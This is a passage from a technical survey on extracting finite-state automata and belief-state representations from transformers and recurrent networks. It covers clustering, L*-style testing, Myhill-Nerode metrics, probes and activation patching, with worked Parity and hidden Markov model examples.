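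Muškardin and colleagues' results for recurrent networks show how much an extracted automaton depends on the tests used to look for its mistakes. For one network, an automaton with eight states reached 100 per cent accuracy, but stronger testing led to one with ten. For another, an automaton with 18 states had an error rate of 0.0002 per cent, but a stronger test found many counterexamples and led to a much larger automaton. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that this second network had learned a regular language imperfectly.

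The task in a second track was to model probabilities, and the track included an eight-block transformer trained on natural-language data. Muškardin and colleagues divided its outputs into 20 intervals and used the intervals as the labels of a Moore machine. After 200 rounds of learning, they had a machine with 1,412 states and a mean squared error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. If most of the probabilities are close to zero, though, a machine that always outputs zero would also have a small error. A diagram with 1,412 states is too large for a reader to learn much from.

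Random tests miss rare strings such as 0101…01, while a breadth-first search through regions of the activations can stop before it reaches the lengths at which a Parity network fails. Researchers can use both methods to offset these weaknesses, and add test strings built for the particular language, such as long valid strings and strings with one error.

### Whose states the machine describes

Another option is to train a recurrent network to copy the transformer, for example by reproducing its output vector, and then run L\* on the copy. The copy has a true hidden state, so the partition search of Weiss and colleagues applies unchanged.

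Neither method above needed this step, because Adriaensen and Maene searched the transformer's own vectors, and Muškardin and colleagues needed only its outputs. A copy might still be useful if it takes much less compute to run, or if the transformer's vectors are a poor guide for finding counterexamples.

Extracting the machine from a copy adds a second source of error, because the machine may match the copy but not the transformer. There are three rates to report: how often the copy agrees with the transformer, how often the machine agrees with the copy, and how often the machine agrees with the transformer. Parity shows why one rate is not enough. If the copy always rejects, L\* will extract a one-state machine that agrees with it perfectly. That machine will agree with a correct Parity network on half of all random strings, and with a network that also rejects everything on all of them.

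The agreement rates also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the copy agreed with the transformer on half of the strings and the machine agreed with the transformer on 99 per cent. Since there are only two possible answers, the machine would have to disagree with the copy on about half of the same strings. It couldn't be a good description of the copy, and its agreement with the transformer would need another explanation, such as a different test set or an error in the table.

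A recurrent copy may also have clearer clusters in its hidden states than the original transformer. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) extracts machines from recurrent networks and takes its results as support for the claim that such networks organise their hidden states much as automata do. It describes attempts to extract them from transformers, including Adriaensen and Maene's, as having had "mixed success". Clear clusters in a recurrent copy could therefore come from the recurrent architecture, so they would not be evidence that the transformer has such clusters.

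Running L\* directly on the transformer avoids that problem, but it doesn't locate any states inside the network. A state in the extracted machine is a set of prefixes for which the transformer gives the same answers on every tested continuation. L\* would extract the same two-state machine for Parity from a transformer that counts ones and from one that composes flips in a tree. Researchers have to examine the activations to find out which method a network uses, or whether it has one vector per state at any layer.

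## Grouping prefix representations into states

If a transformer represents an automaton's states internally, its vectors may be similar for prefixes that reach the same state and dissimilar for prefixes that reach different states. Researchers who study recurrent networks call this assumption the *clustering hypothesis*. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* describes many of their extraction algorithms as versions of a single recipe based on it. The recipe can be adapted to a transformer's prefix representations, but the machine it returns then depends heavily on the researcher's choices.

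### From vectors to a machine

For a transformer, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a set of prefixes. For as many of them as possible, include the extension by each symbol.
2. Run the transformer on every prefix. Record its output label and its vector at a chosen layer.
3. Cluster the vectors. K-means, a common method, places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each cluster is a provisional state.
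4. For each cluster and each symbol, find the clusters that contain the extended prefixes. If there is only one, draw an arrow to it.
5. If there are several, or if the prefixes in a cluster have different labels, split the cluster and return to step 4.
6. Merge states that no continuation can distinguish.
7. Run the finished machine on new strings and measure its agreement rate with the transformer.

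Many of the older algorithms replace step 5 with a vote. If most prefixes in a cluster move to one particular cluster on reading a 1, the machine gets a transition to that cluster, and the algorithm ignores the other prefixes. This always produces a deterministic machine, but it discards the evidence that the original cluster was not a state.

Another approach is to start with too many states and merge similar ones. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) give every sampled prefix its own state and arrange the states in a tree. They then merge two states if the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both, and the prefixes' vectors point in nearly the same direction. For $(01)^*$, merging 01 with ε turns a branch of the tree into a loop, so the machine can also handle 0101 and longer strings that were not in the sample. This method doesn't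 require choosing k, but it does need a threshold for how close the directions must be.

The method worked on simple recurrent networks for all seven Tomita languages. It worked better when training had continued after the networks reached perfect accuracy, because the extra training made their internal state vectors cluster more tightly. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* cites several studies that found accurate extraction far harder for gated networks such as LSTMs.

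### Who draws the arrows

Merrill and Tsilivis assume that each vector contains the network's full state, which is true of the hidden vector in a simple recurrent network. Having the full state in one vector also makes the arrows between states easy to test. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes starting a network at points inside one cluster and feeding it a single symbol. The resulting vectors all fell in a single cluster. Another network in the paper had eight clusters, some of them equivalent, and step 6 removes this kind of duplication.

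A transformer can't continue from a single prefix representation, because the next position also attends to earlier positions at every layer. An arrow from cluster A to cluster B on symbol 1 means only that appending a 1 to the sampled prefixes in A produced vectors in B. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024), which builds such transitions for transformers without a causal mask, acknowledges that they are more of a "simulation" than a true account of how the network works.

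In a causally masked transformer, attention at the new position could retrieve an estimate of the previous state from a lower layer or go back to the original symbols. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that ordinary next-symbol training does not push the network toward a compact running state, since attention can retrieve old symbols whenever they are needed.

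Some transformers keep a running state anyway. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a model that predicts turns on taxi rides through Manhattan. When they erased the model's earlier estimates of the taxi's position, the current intersection became harder to read from the model's activations. Erasing the earlier moves had no such effect. So something in this model corresponds to an arrow from one state to the next, but steps 1 to 7 alone would not have revealed it.

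Step 5 can fail in a way that finer clustering cannot fix, because the vector at one layer is not the whole state. Suppose the Parity network that composes functions stores only "flip" or "keep" for the last two symbols after its first layer. The prefixes 01 and 10 then have the same vector, "flip". Adding a 1 gives 011, whose last two symbols compose to "keep", and 101, whose last two compose to "flip". The arrows for 1 therefore conflict, but clustering cannot separate 01 from 10 because their vectors are identical.

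Recurrent networks can produce endless conflicts for a different reason. In some of these networks, nearby vectors keep moving apart, so even very small clusters eventually split. Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, ran a small recurrent network from a thousand starting points within a distance of 0.01. By the seventh step, the points were on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs.

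### Four prefixes of Parity

K-means may group the vectors by something other than the state, even when they encode the state. Suppose a Parity network gives each prefix a vector with two coordinates. The first is −2 if the last symbol is 0 and 2 if it is 1. The second is −1 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. A trained network could have vectors like this, since its output layer can ignore the first coordinate.

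| Prefix | Vector | State |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | (−2, −1) | even |
| 10 | (−2, 1) | odd |
| 01 | (2, 1) | odd |
| 11 | (2, −1) | even |

With k = 2, K-means puts 00 with 10 and 01 with 11, so the clusters are "ends in 0" and "ends in 1". The squared distances to the two centres add up to 4, compared with 16 if the clusters matched the states. The clusters' arrows never conflict, because every 0 leads to the first cluster and every 1 to the second.

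This machine is deterministic, but it agrees with a correct Parity network on only half of random strings of two or more symbols, no matter how its clusters are labeled. Each cluster contains both an odd prefix and an even one, so the mistake shows up only in the labels, and an extraction that checks only the arrows would miss it.

With k = 3, one of the two pairs still shares a cluster. If that pair is 00 and 10, adding a 1 gives 001, which is odd, and 101, which is even. These fall in different clusters, so step 5 splits the pair. With k = 4, each prefix has its own cluster, and step 6 merges the four states into the correct two. Running K-means with k = 2 gives the wrong machine, even though the correct machine has two states.

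Length can have an even larger effect. If a third coordinate records the number of symbols in the prefix, and the sample contains equally many prefixes of each length from 1 to 20, the variance of the length is about 33, compared with 4 for the last symbol and 1 for parity. Two clusters would then separate prefixes of up to ten symbols from longer ones. Nine-tenths of the short prefixes remain short when a symbol is added, so under a majority vote the machine never leaves the "short" state and gives every string the same label.

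Subtracting the average vector for each length before clustering would remove this effect. A similar effect may explain an early observation about recurrent networks, mentioned in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), that clusters become unstable as strings get longer. But the networks in that early work had only two hidden units, so the observation is weak evidence about larger ones.

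### The layer and the number of clusters

An early layer may not yet contain the state, as with the Parity network that composes functions. In a late layer, the vectors may already be organised around the network's output. For example, in D4 with next valid symbols, depths one, two and three have the same label, so their vectors could be close together even if the network keeps track of the depth.

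For the Manhattan model, Beckmann and colleagues computed an average vector for each of 4,516 intersections and sorted the intersections into 104 groups by which moves are legal there. For 91 per cent of intersections, the vector was closer in direction to its own group's average than to any other group's. Clustering these vectors with a small k could therefore produce clusters that each correspond to a set of legal moves and contain many different intersections.

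The layer mattered too. Assigning each prefix to the nearest average vector identified the intersection 99.7 per cent of the time at layer 18 of 48. In deeper layers this method got worse, while a trained linear classifier could still read the intersection. The position was still in the vectors, but it no longer determined which ones were close together. (Both methods used the true intersections as labels, so they had an advantage over ordinary clustering.)

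Kolen made a more general point about such choices using a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer samples the dot's position at regular intervals and records only "left" or "right". The resulting language is context-free, a class more complex than the regular languages. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the language becomes context-sensitive, which is more complex still, even though the wheel is the same. An extracted machine partly reflects how the researcher divided the space, so researchers should repeat the extraction with other layers and values of k before drawing conclusions from its number of states.

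### A test with known hidden states

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested whether K-means recovers states from transformers trained on data from a *hidden Markov model*, a random process that moves between states with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. X's process had four states and six symbols. From the first state, for example, it stayed put with probability 0.70, moved to the second state with probability 0.20 and moved to the third with 0.10.

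These probabilities were the same in three settings, which differed only in how clearly a symbol reveals the state. The first state emits its most common symbol 78 per cent of the time in the easy setting, 45 per cent in the medium one and 24 per cent in the hard one. Unlike a deterministic automaton, the process can be in different hidden states after the same prefix, so even an ideal observer can only assign each state a probability. The most probable state is the true one 56 per cent of the time in the easy setting and 38 per cent in the hard one.

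X trained five transformers per setting, 15 in all. Each had two layers, four attention heads and vectors of width 64, and was trained on 1,200 strings of 40 symbols. All 15 came within about 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) per symbol of the best possible predictions. X then clustered the vectors from one point in the residual stream with k = 4 and used the true states to match each cluster to a hidden state. X fixed the clusters and their matches before looking at the test strings.

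The order of clusters along those test strings gives a table of estimated transition probabilities. X measured the table's error as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between each true row and the estimated one, averaged over the four rows. A perfect match scores zero, and a table that makes all four moves equally likely would score about 0.37.

| Setting | Trained | Untrained | Random labels | Shuffled labels | Last four symbols |
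|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 | 0.379 | 1.032 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.355 | 0.964 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 | 0.367 | 0.779 |

The results in the easy setting can't support a claim that the transformers learned the states. The trained networks do well there compared with shuffled or random labels, but untrained networks with the same architecture and random weights (the untrained column) have an error almost as low. The difference of about 0.006 is well within what five runs could produce by chance (p = 0.32).

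The explanation is probably the same as in the Parity example. Even with random weights, a prefix representation contains the vector of the latest symbol, and in the easy setting that symbol usually identifies the state that emitted it. Clusters based on the latest symbol would therefore match the hidden states fairly well without any training. A low transition error shows that the states can be recovered from the activations, but it may be just as easy to recover them from the input.

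In the medium setting, training reduced the error in all five runs, by 0.049 on average (p = 0.0086). This is the best evidence in the experiment that training organised the vectors around the hidden states. In the hard setting, the trained networks did no better than random labels, but their predictions were close to the best possible, so a network can evidently predict well without four separate clusters.

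The column for the last four symbols is probably a poor control, so the transformers' easy win over it is weaker support for them than it looks. The column comes from running K-means on a plain list of those symbols, which gives the symbol four places back as much weight as the latest, and its scores are much worse than random. When X instead fitted a linear map from the same four symbols to the exact probabilities of the hidden states, it was at least as accurate as a linear map from the trained activations in every setting. K-means therefore missed information that the four symbols contained.

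X also measured how well each recovered state predicts the next one. In the easy setting, knowing the current cluster improved predictions of the next by 0.104 nats, and also knowing the previous cluster added only 0.011, so a machine with one-step transitions is a reasonable approximation there. Knowing the current cluster improved predictions by 0.032 nats in the medium setting and almost zero in the hard one. Results also worsened with difficulty under a different set of transition probabilities, with errors of 0.158, 0.324 and 0.466 in the easy, medium and hard settings. Random labels gave an error of 0.408, lower than the error in the hard setting.

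### Swapping and forcing the clusters

X next changed the activations to test whether the clusters matter for the network's predictions. In the first test, X replaced a vector with one from another string and measured the change in predicted probabilities, again as a KL divergence. If the clusters are good states, a replacement from the same cluster should make little difference.

| Setting | Same cluster | Different cluster |
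|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0087 | 0.2356 |
| Medium | 0.0073 | 0.0795 |
| Hard | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

The second test replaced the vector at position 12 with the centre of a chosen cluster. The network's prediction should then resemble the symbol probabilities of the corresponding hidden state. The numbers below measure the remaining difference between the prediction and those probabilities.

| Setting | No replacement | Centre of the right cluster | Centre of a wrong cluster |
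|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium settings, the choice of cluster clearly affects the predictions. In the hard setting, the correct centre and a wrong one work equally well, so the improvement does not depend on which state the centre represents.

These tests show more than the transition table does because they depend on how the network uses its vectors. But clusters that differed only in the latest symbol would also pass the swap test, since the best prediction depends on that symbol. The evidence is more convincing in the medium setting, where the swaps, the forcing and the comparison with untrained networks all support the same conclusion.

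The networks were small, and X changed activations at only one layer. X also gave k-means the correct number of states and used the true labels to match clusters to states, help that k-means wouldn't normally have. X added the comparison with untrained networks after the main experiment. X draws no conclusions about large language models.

### Checking the continuations

Vafa and colleagues avoid the problems of comparing representations geometrically by looking only at the model's outputs. They use two tests based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. *Compression* measures whether prefixes that reach the same state get the same continuations, and *distinction* measures whether prefixes that reach different states get different ones.

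"Extracting Finite-State Machines from Transformers" measures compression by taking two prefixes that reach the same state and sampling 30 continuations from the model after the first. The pair passes only if the model also gives every symbol of those continuations a probability above 1 per cent after the second prefix.

The distinction metrics use the shortest continuations that are valid from one state but not from the other. In D4, for example, 11 closes two brackets, so it is valid from depth two but not from depth one. *Recall* is the share of these true differences that the model also makes, and *precision* is the share of the model's differences that are true. A model that ignores the state has zero recall, no matter how often its next symbol is valid.

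Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi rides through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each ride starts with an origin and a destination and continues with moves such as "N" or "SW", so the state is the current intersection and the destination. Some models were trained on shortest paths, some on shortest paths with random variation in the street lengths, and some on random walks. They also tested two models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games.

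| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, varied shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Nearly 100 per cent of the Manhattan models' preferred next moves were legal, and a linear classifier could identify the current intersection from their last layer more than 90 per cent of the time. Neither result showed how badly the shortest-path models would do. Untrained networks scored zero on all three measures for Manhattan, so the Manhattan data doesn't have the same problem as the easy hidden Markov data.

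The compression score depends heavily on the length of the continuations. The random-walk model scored 100 per cent with one-symbol continuations and 50 per cent with continuations that ran to the end of the ride. The practical effects appeared when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of a model's moves with random legal ones. The shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99 per cent to 69 per cent with 1 per cent of moves replaced, and to 8 per cent with 10 per cent replaced. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time with three-quarters of its moves replaced.

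Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to several language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression. They write that no model scored above 40 per cent on compression, but their table lists 0.53 for one of the Qwen models. In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, Park and Choi (2026) conjecture that large models reuse one internal component for all the inputs they treat alike, though so far their evidence comes only from the models' behaviour.

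Researchers can also measure compression and distinction on activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares the sets of MLP neurons that are active on two prompts. Compression is the number of shared neurons divided by the number active on either prompt, and distinction is one minus that ratio. The paper concludes that transformers which write out intermediate steps recover the automaton. However, the written steps are part of the prompt, so if they name the state, shared neurons could reflect similar text.

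### A correct map with wrong continuations

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their transformers were far from recovering the map of Manhattan. They reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes and found impossible streets and flyovers. Beckmann and colleagues examined the same model and found a largely correct map in its activations.

They looked at 146 pairs of prefixes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations after both prefixes indicated the correct shared intersection. They then kept the prefixes fixed and moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the activations after both prefixes still indicated the correct intersection 99.8 per cent of the time.

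Their explanation is that the model loses track of its position later in the ride. The vectors for thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one weakens when the model has already made many moves but is still far from its destination, a combination that is rare in training. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the model may choose a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position.

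The amount of training also affects the score. Teoh and colleagues trained a transformer on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, and it scored 0.65 on compression. Adding an objective that made the transformer predict its own next vector raised the score to 0.71.

The two studies of the random-walk model are compatible because they measure different things. Clustering the model's activations at layer 18 could put both prefixes of a failed pair in the same state, while L\* would separate them if it tested the continuation that failed.

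## When the state is a probability distribution

A prefix determines the automaton's state in a regular language, but in a hidden Markov model like X's it determines only a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the prefix.

The Myhill-Nerode relation has a probabilistic version, in which two prefixes are equivalent if they give every continuation the same probability. Its equivalence classes are called *causal states*. A process with only two hidden states can have infinitely many causal states, so a network trained to predict the process's next symbol may have no finite automaton to learn.

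### Updating a belief

Write $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ for the probability that a process in hidden state i emits the symbol x and moves to state j. A belief η is a row vector with one probability per hidden state. After the symbol x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Before the first symbol, the observer in *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) uses the share of time that the process spends in each state in the long run.

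Take a process with two states, A and B. From A, it always emits a 1, then stays or moves to B with equal probability. From B, it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. With A listed first, the matrices are

$$T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2\\0&1/2\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1/2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A 0 always leads to A, so the belief after a 0 is (1, 0). If a 1 follows, multiplying by $T^{(1)}$ gives (1/2, 1/2), which already adds up to one. A second 1 gives (1/4, 1/2), and dividing by the total of 3/4 gives (1/3, 2/3).

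After n ones, the belief is (1/(n+1), n/(n+1)). The probability that the next symbol is 0 is half the probability of B, so as n grows, it rises from 0 to 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8, and approaches 1/2 without reaching it. Every run length therefore has its own causal state. This is a version of the Simple Nonunifilar Source. *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2014) uses that source as an example of a two-state process that takes infinitely many states to predict.

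### When beliefs collapse to automaton states

The Even Process also has two states. From A, it either emits a 0 and stays or emits a 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. From B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A, so the number of 1s between two 0s is always even. The table compares the two processes after a 0.

| Symbols since the last 0 | Belief, Simple Nonunifilar Source | Belief, Even Process |
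|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) |
| 11 | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 0) |
| 111 | (1/4, 3/4) | (0, 1) |

Before the first 0, an observer of the Even Process alternates between two beliefs about the hidden state, (2/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2), switching with each 1. After the first 0, the observer is always certain of the hidden state, which leaves only two possible beliefs, one for each state. These four beliefs and the moves between them form a finite automaton.

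A 0 reveals the hidden state in both processes, but the observer stays certain only in the Even Process. There, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state, a property that *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010) calls *unifilarity*. In the other process, a 1 from A can lead to either state, so the observer is uncertain again after one symbol.

Beliefs therefore collapse to automaton states if the process is unifilar and some finite string reveals its state. *Asymptotic Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010) points out that almost every infinite sequence from such a process contains a string that does this. If a unifilar process has no such string, an observer may become increasingly certain of the state but never completely sure.

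The languages in earlier sections are the simplest case. An automaton for $(01)^*$ or Parity starts in a known state and moves deterministically, so the belief always assigns probability 1 to a single state. But *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes infinitely many causal states as typical when a process isn't unifilar.

### A fractal in the residual stream

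*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next symbol represent beliefs. Its main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol associated with its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075, so no symbol reveals the state with certainty.

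A belief about Mess3 is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. Each symbol maps the triangle into a smaller region towards one corner. The next symbol does the same to the result, so the regions contain smaller, distorted copies of the whole. The beliefs form a fractal, which *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) identifies as a Sierpinski gasket with uncountably many points.

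The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, vectors of width 64 and a context of ten symbols. For every possible prefix, Shai and colleagues recorded the prefix representation a at the last layer and calculated the correct belief b. They then used ordinary least squares to fit a linear map, b ≈ Wa + c. The fit had a mean squared error of about 0.0004, and the fractal appeared when they plotted the map's output.

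The fit was nearly as good when the researchers fitted the map to 20 per cent of the prefixes and tested it on the rest. The fit also improved as the transformer trained. When they shuffled the beliefs among the prefixes, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the regression can't produce the fractal from arbitrary labels.

Their second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, so a finite automaton can track the current belief exactly. Many of these beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol, just as several depths of D4 have the same label.

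Shai and colleagues couldn't recover the 36 beliefs from any single layer, but they could when they joined the vectors from all layers. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities. The last layer only has to produce the next prediction, and later positions can get other information from lower layers. Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many numbers, which makes a good fit easier.

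### Adding up the evidence

The belief update is recursive, and a transformer layer can't pass results from one position to the next. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how one-layer transformers approximate it on versions of Mess3. They found that attention adds a separate correction for each symbol:

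$$P(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d\mid z_s)-P(S_d)\big].$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at position d and $z_s$ is the symbol at position s. Each bracket is the change a symbol would make to the belief if the observer had seen only that symbol. If the process moves to each of the other states with probability x, the change from a symbol n positions back shrinks in proportion to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. In the trained network, attention weights fell with distance at this rate and hardly depended on which symbols were in the string.

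The sum is only an approximation. Suppose x is 0.15 and a state emits its own symbol 60 per cent of the time. After the same symbol appears twice in a row, the sum gives that symbol's state a probability of 0.747, close to the correct 0.735. After a long run of that symbol, the sum approaches 0.926, while the correct value approaches 0.818. With the clearer symbols that Shai and colleagues used, the sum after two in a row would be 1.29, which isn't a valid probability.

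After attention, the vectors form a different fractal from the correct one, and the MLP then bends it into approximately the right shape. Piotrowski and colleagues' formula closely matches the vectors after attention when states emit their own symbols 20 to 60 per cent of the time, and less closely outside that range. They don't have a formula for what the MLP does. The counting construction for Parity divides the work between attention and the MLP in a similar way.

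The theory also predicts when one head will not be enough. If x is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, and the correction from a symbol should change sign with each step back. One head can't produce these alternating signs because attention weights can't be negative. One-head transformers trained on such data represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions. With a second head, the value vectors of the two heads pointed in opposite directions, and the network reproduced the alternating signs.

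### Several hidden processes at once

A joint belief about several processes can require many dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on five independent processes, giving each combination of outputs its own symbol so that the transformer never saw the outputs separately. A full joint belief would need 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about the five processes need only ten in total. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's vectors, and a linear map could recover the belief about each process.

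Someone extracting states from this network would do better to look for the separate processes first. Five independent three-state automata have 243 joint states, so clustering whole vectors could produce many clusters and obscure a simple structure.

The dimensions needn't correspond to the states of any ordinary hidden Markov model, though. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that networks also learn descriptions from generalised probability theories when those descriptions need fewer dimensions.

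### What a probe can find without training

A *probe* is a linear map from activations to beliefs. A good fit doesn't prove that training created the beliefs or that the network uses them. On X's data, a probe did about as well on an untrained network's activations, or on just the last four symbols, as on a trained network's activations. If old symbols have little effect on the belief, a network that keeps only recent ones will contain most of the information needed to compute it.

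With Mess3, a linear probe also can't tell whether the network represents beliefs or next-symbol probabilities. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that the two are linear functions of each other. The RRXOR result is better evidence that transformers represent beliefs, even though the picture is less striking.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network uses the directions that a probe finds. They changed the activations so that the probe would output a different belief, then checked whether the network's predictions changed to match. The predictions hardly changed when the probe was fitted with ordinary least squares, the method used to produce the original fractal, but mostly changed as they should when it was fitted with *ridge regression*, which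 penalises large weights.

| Probe | Error in reading beliefs | Error in predictions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

The ordinary least squares probe read beliefs more accurately but was useless for changing the network's predictions. Ordinary least squares can put a huge weight on a direction that barely varies if that direction is even slightly correlated with the belief. In this network, over 90 per cent of the probe's squared weight was on a direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Testing on new prefixes didn't reveal the problem, because the probe still read beliefs accurately there. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that worked best for changing predictions, so their result shows that a usable belief direction exists, but not that ridge regression will always find it.

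Other experiments support the view that networks use these beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two interacting agents. Replacing the network's belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence closed about 98 per cent of the gap to the correct new prediction, though this did not work well for every process tested.

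Balcells and colleagues tested six existing language models that had not been trained specifically on data from hidden Markov models. They prompted them with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, chosen because the language models could predict their output well. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about beliefs than a linear map could recover from even the exact next-symbol probabilities.

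Recent letters didn't fully explain the result either. For most of the processes, probes recovered more about beliefs than when each letter depended only on the one before. Even in that case, the probes did surprisingly well. Replacing the beliefs at the last ten positions moved the models' predictions towards the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether information beyond the next-symbol probabilities affects later predictions.

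### How many states to keep

When a process has infinitely many belief states, an extracted automaton can still be useful, but its number of states depends on how much error the researcher will accept. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) notes that researchers previously had to group infinite sets of belief states into finite ones to work with them. For the Simple Nonunifilar Source, an automaton could keep separate states for runs of zero to four ones and put all longer runs in a sixth. There, the true probability of a 0 is between 0.417 and 0.5, so a prediction of 0.458 is never off by more than 0.042. With twelve states, the largest error would be half as big.

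This changes how to interpret some failed extractions. In X's hard setting, where K-means failed, the correct beliefs may not form four separate groups. Splitting clusters until no conflicts remain could also go on forever, even with a perfect network.

In such cases, the belief account gives researchers a correct target for each prefix, but not the single correct number of states that the Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees for a regular language. It also doesn't show how the network gets from one belief to the next. Piotrowski and colleagues' transformers attended to the earlier symbols at every position, so an arrow between two beliefs would describe how the beliefs change, but not a step in the network's computation.

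If an automaton extracted for Parity or D4 keeps growing as the prefixes get longer, something has gone wrong, but a perfect predictor of Mess3 would produce the same growth.

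## Changing activations to test for a state

Clusters and probes can show that a state is recoverable from a transformer's activations, but the network may compute its answers from something else. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a probe could read the bracket depth from the residual stream of small two-layer transformers, yet removing the directions it used had little effect on accuracy. The essential step was in one layer's attention, which retrieves the most recent unclosed bracket.

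*Activation patching* tests what information a network uses. Researchers run the network on two inputs and copy an activation vector from one run, the donor, into the other, the recipient. If the vector contains the state, later outputs should match those for the donor's prefix followed by the recipient's remaining symbols. A foreign vector can also change the output by disrupting the network, so *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that repeat their layers, checks whether a swap produces the specific computation that the donor's state implies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching unrelated vectors as a control.

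This test can work almost perfectly in recurrent networks. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained six recurrent networks on A5, the even permutations of five objects. Partway through training, the networks tracked where two objects were but could not distinguish the three possible arrangements of the others, which gives 20 classes of states. Zhang and Li found a subspace of three or seven dimensions that distinguished the classes, and replaced only that part of the recurrent state with the donor's. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0 to 99.9 per cent of predictions matched the result of applying the recipient's symbols to the donor's class. When they replaced everything except that subspace, the predictions mostly followed the recipient's class.

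### How a transformer can bypass the swap

In a transformer, later positions can also attend to the original symbols. For example, in the Parity string 1011, we could replace the vector at position 2 after layer 1 with the corresponding vector from 0011. The recipient's prefix, 10, has odd parity, and the donor's prefix, 00, has even parity. Both prefixes end in 0, so a change in the latest symbol can't explain any effect of the swap. The table shows the answers that three kinds of network would give. In the recurrent network, the swap replaces the hidden vector after two symbols.

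| Position | 1011, no swap | 0011, no swap | Recurrent network after swap | Counting transformer after swap | Composing transformer after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | odd | even | even | even | even |
| 3 | even | odd | odd | even | even |
| 4 | odd | even | even | odd | even |

After the swap, the recurrent network follows the donor. But the counting transformer's first layer counts the ones, and positions 3 and 4 read the original symbols directly in that layer, so the swap changes only the answer at position 2.

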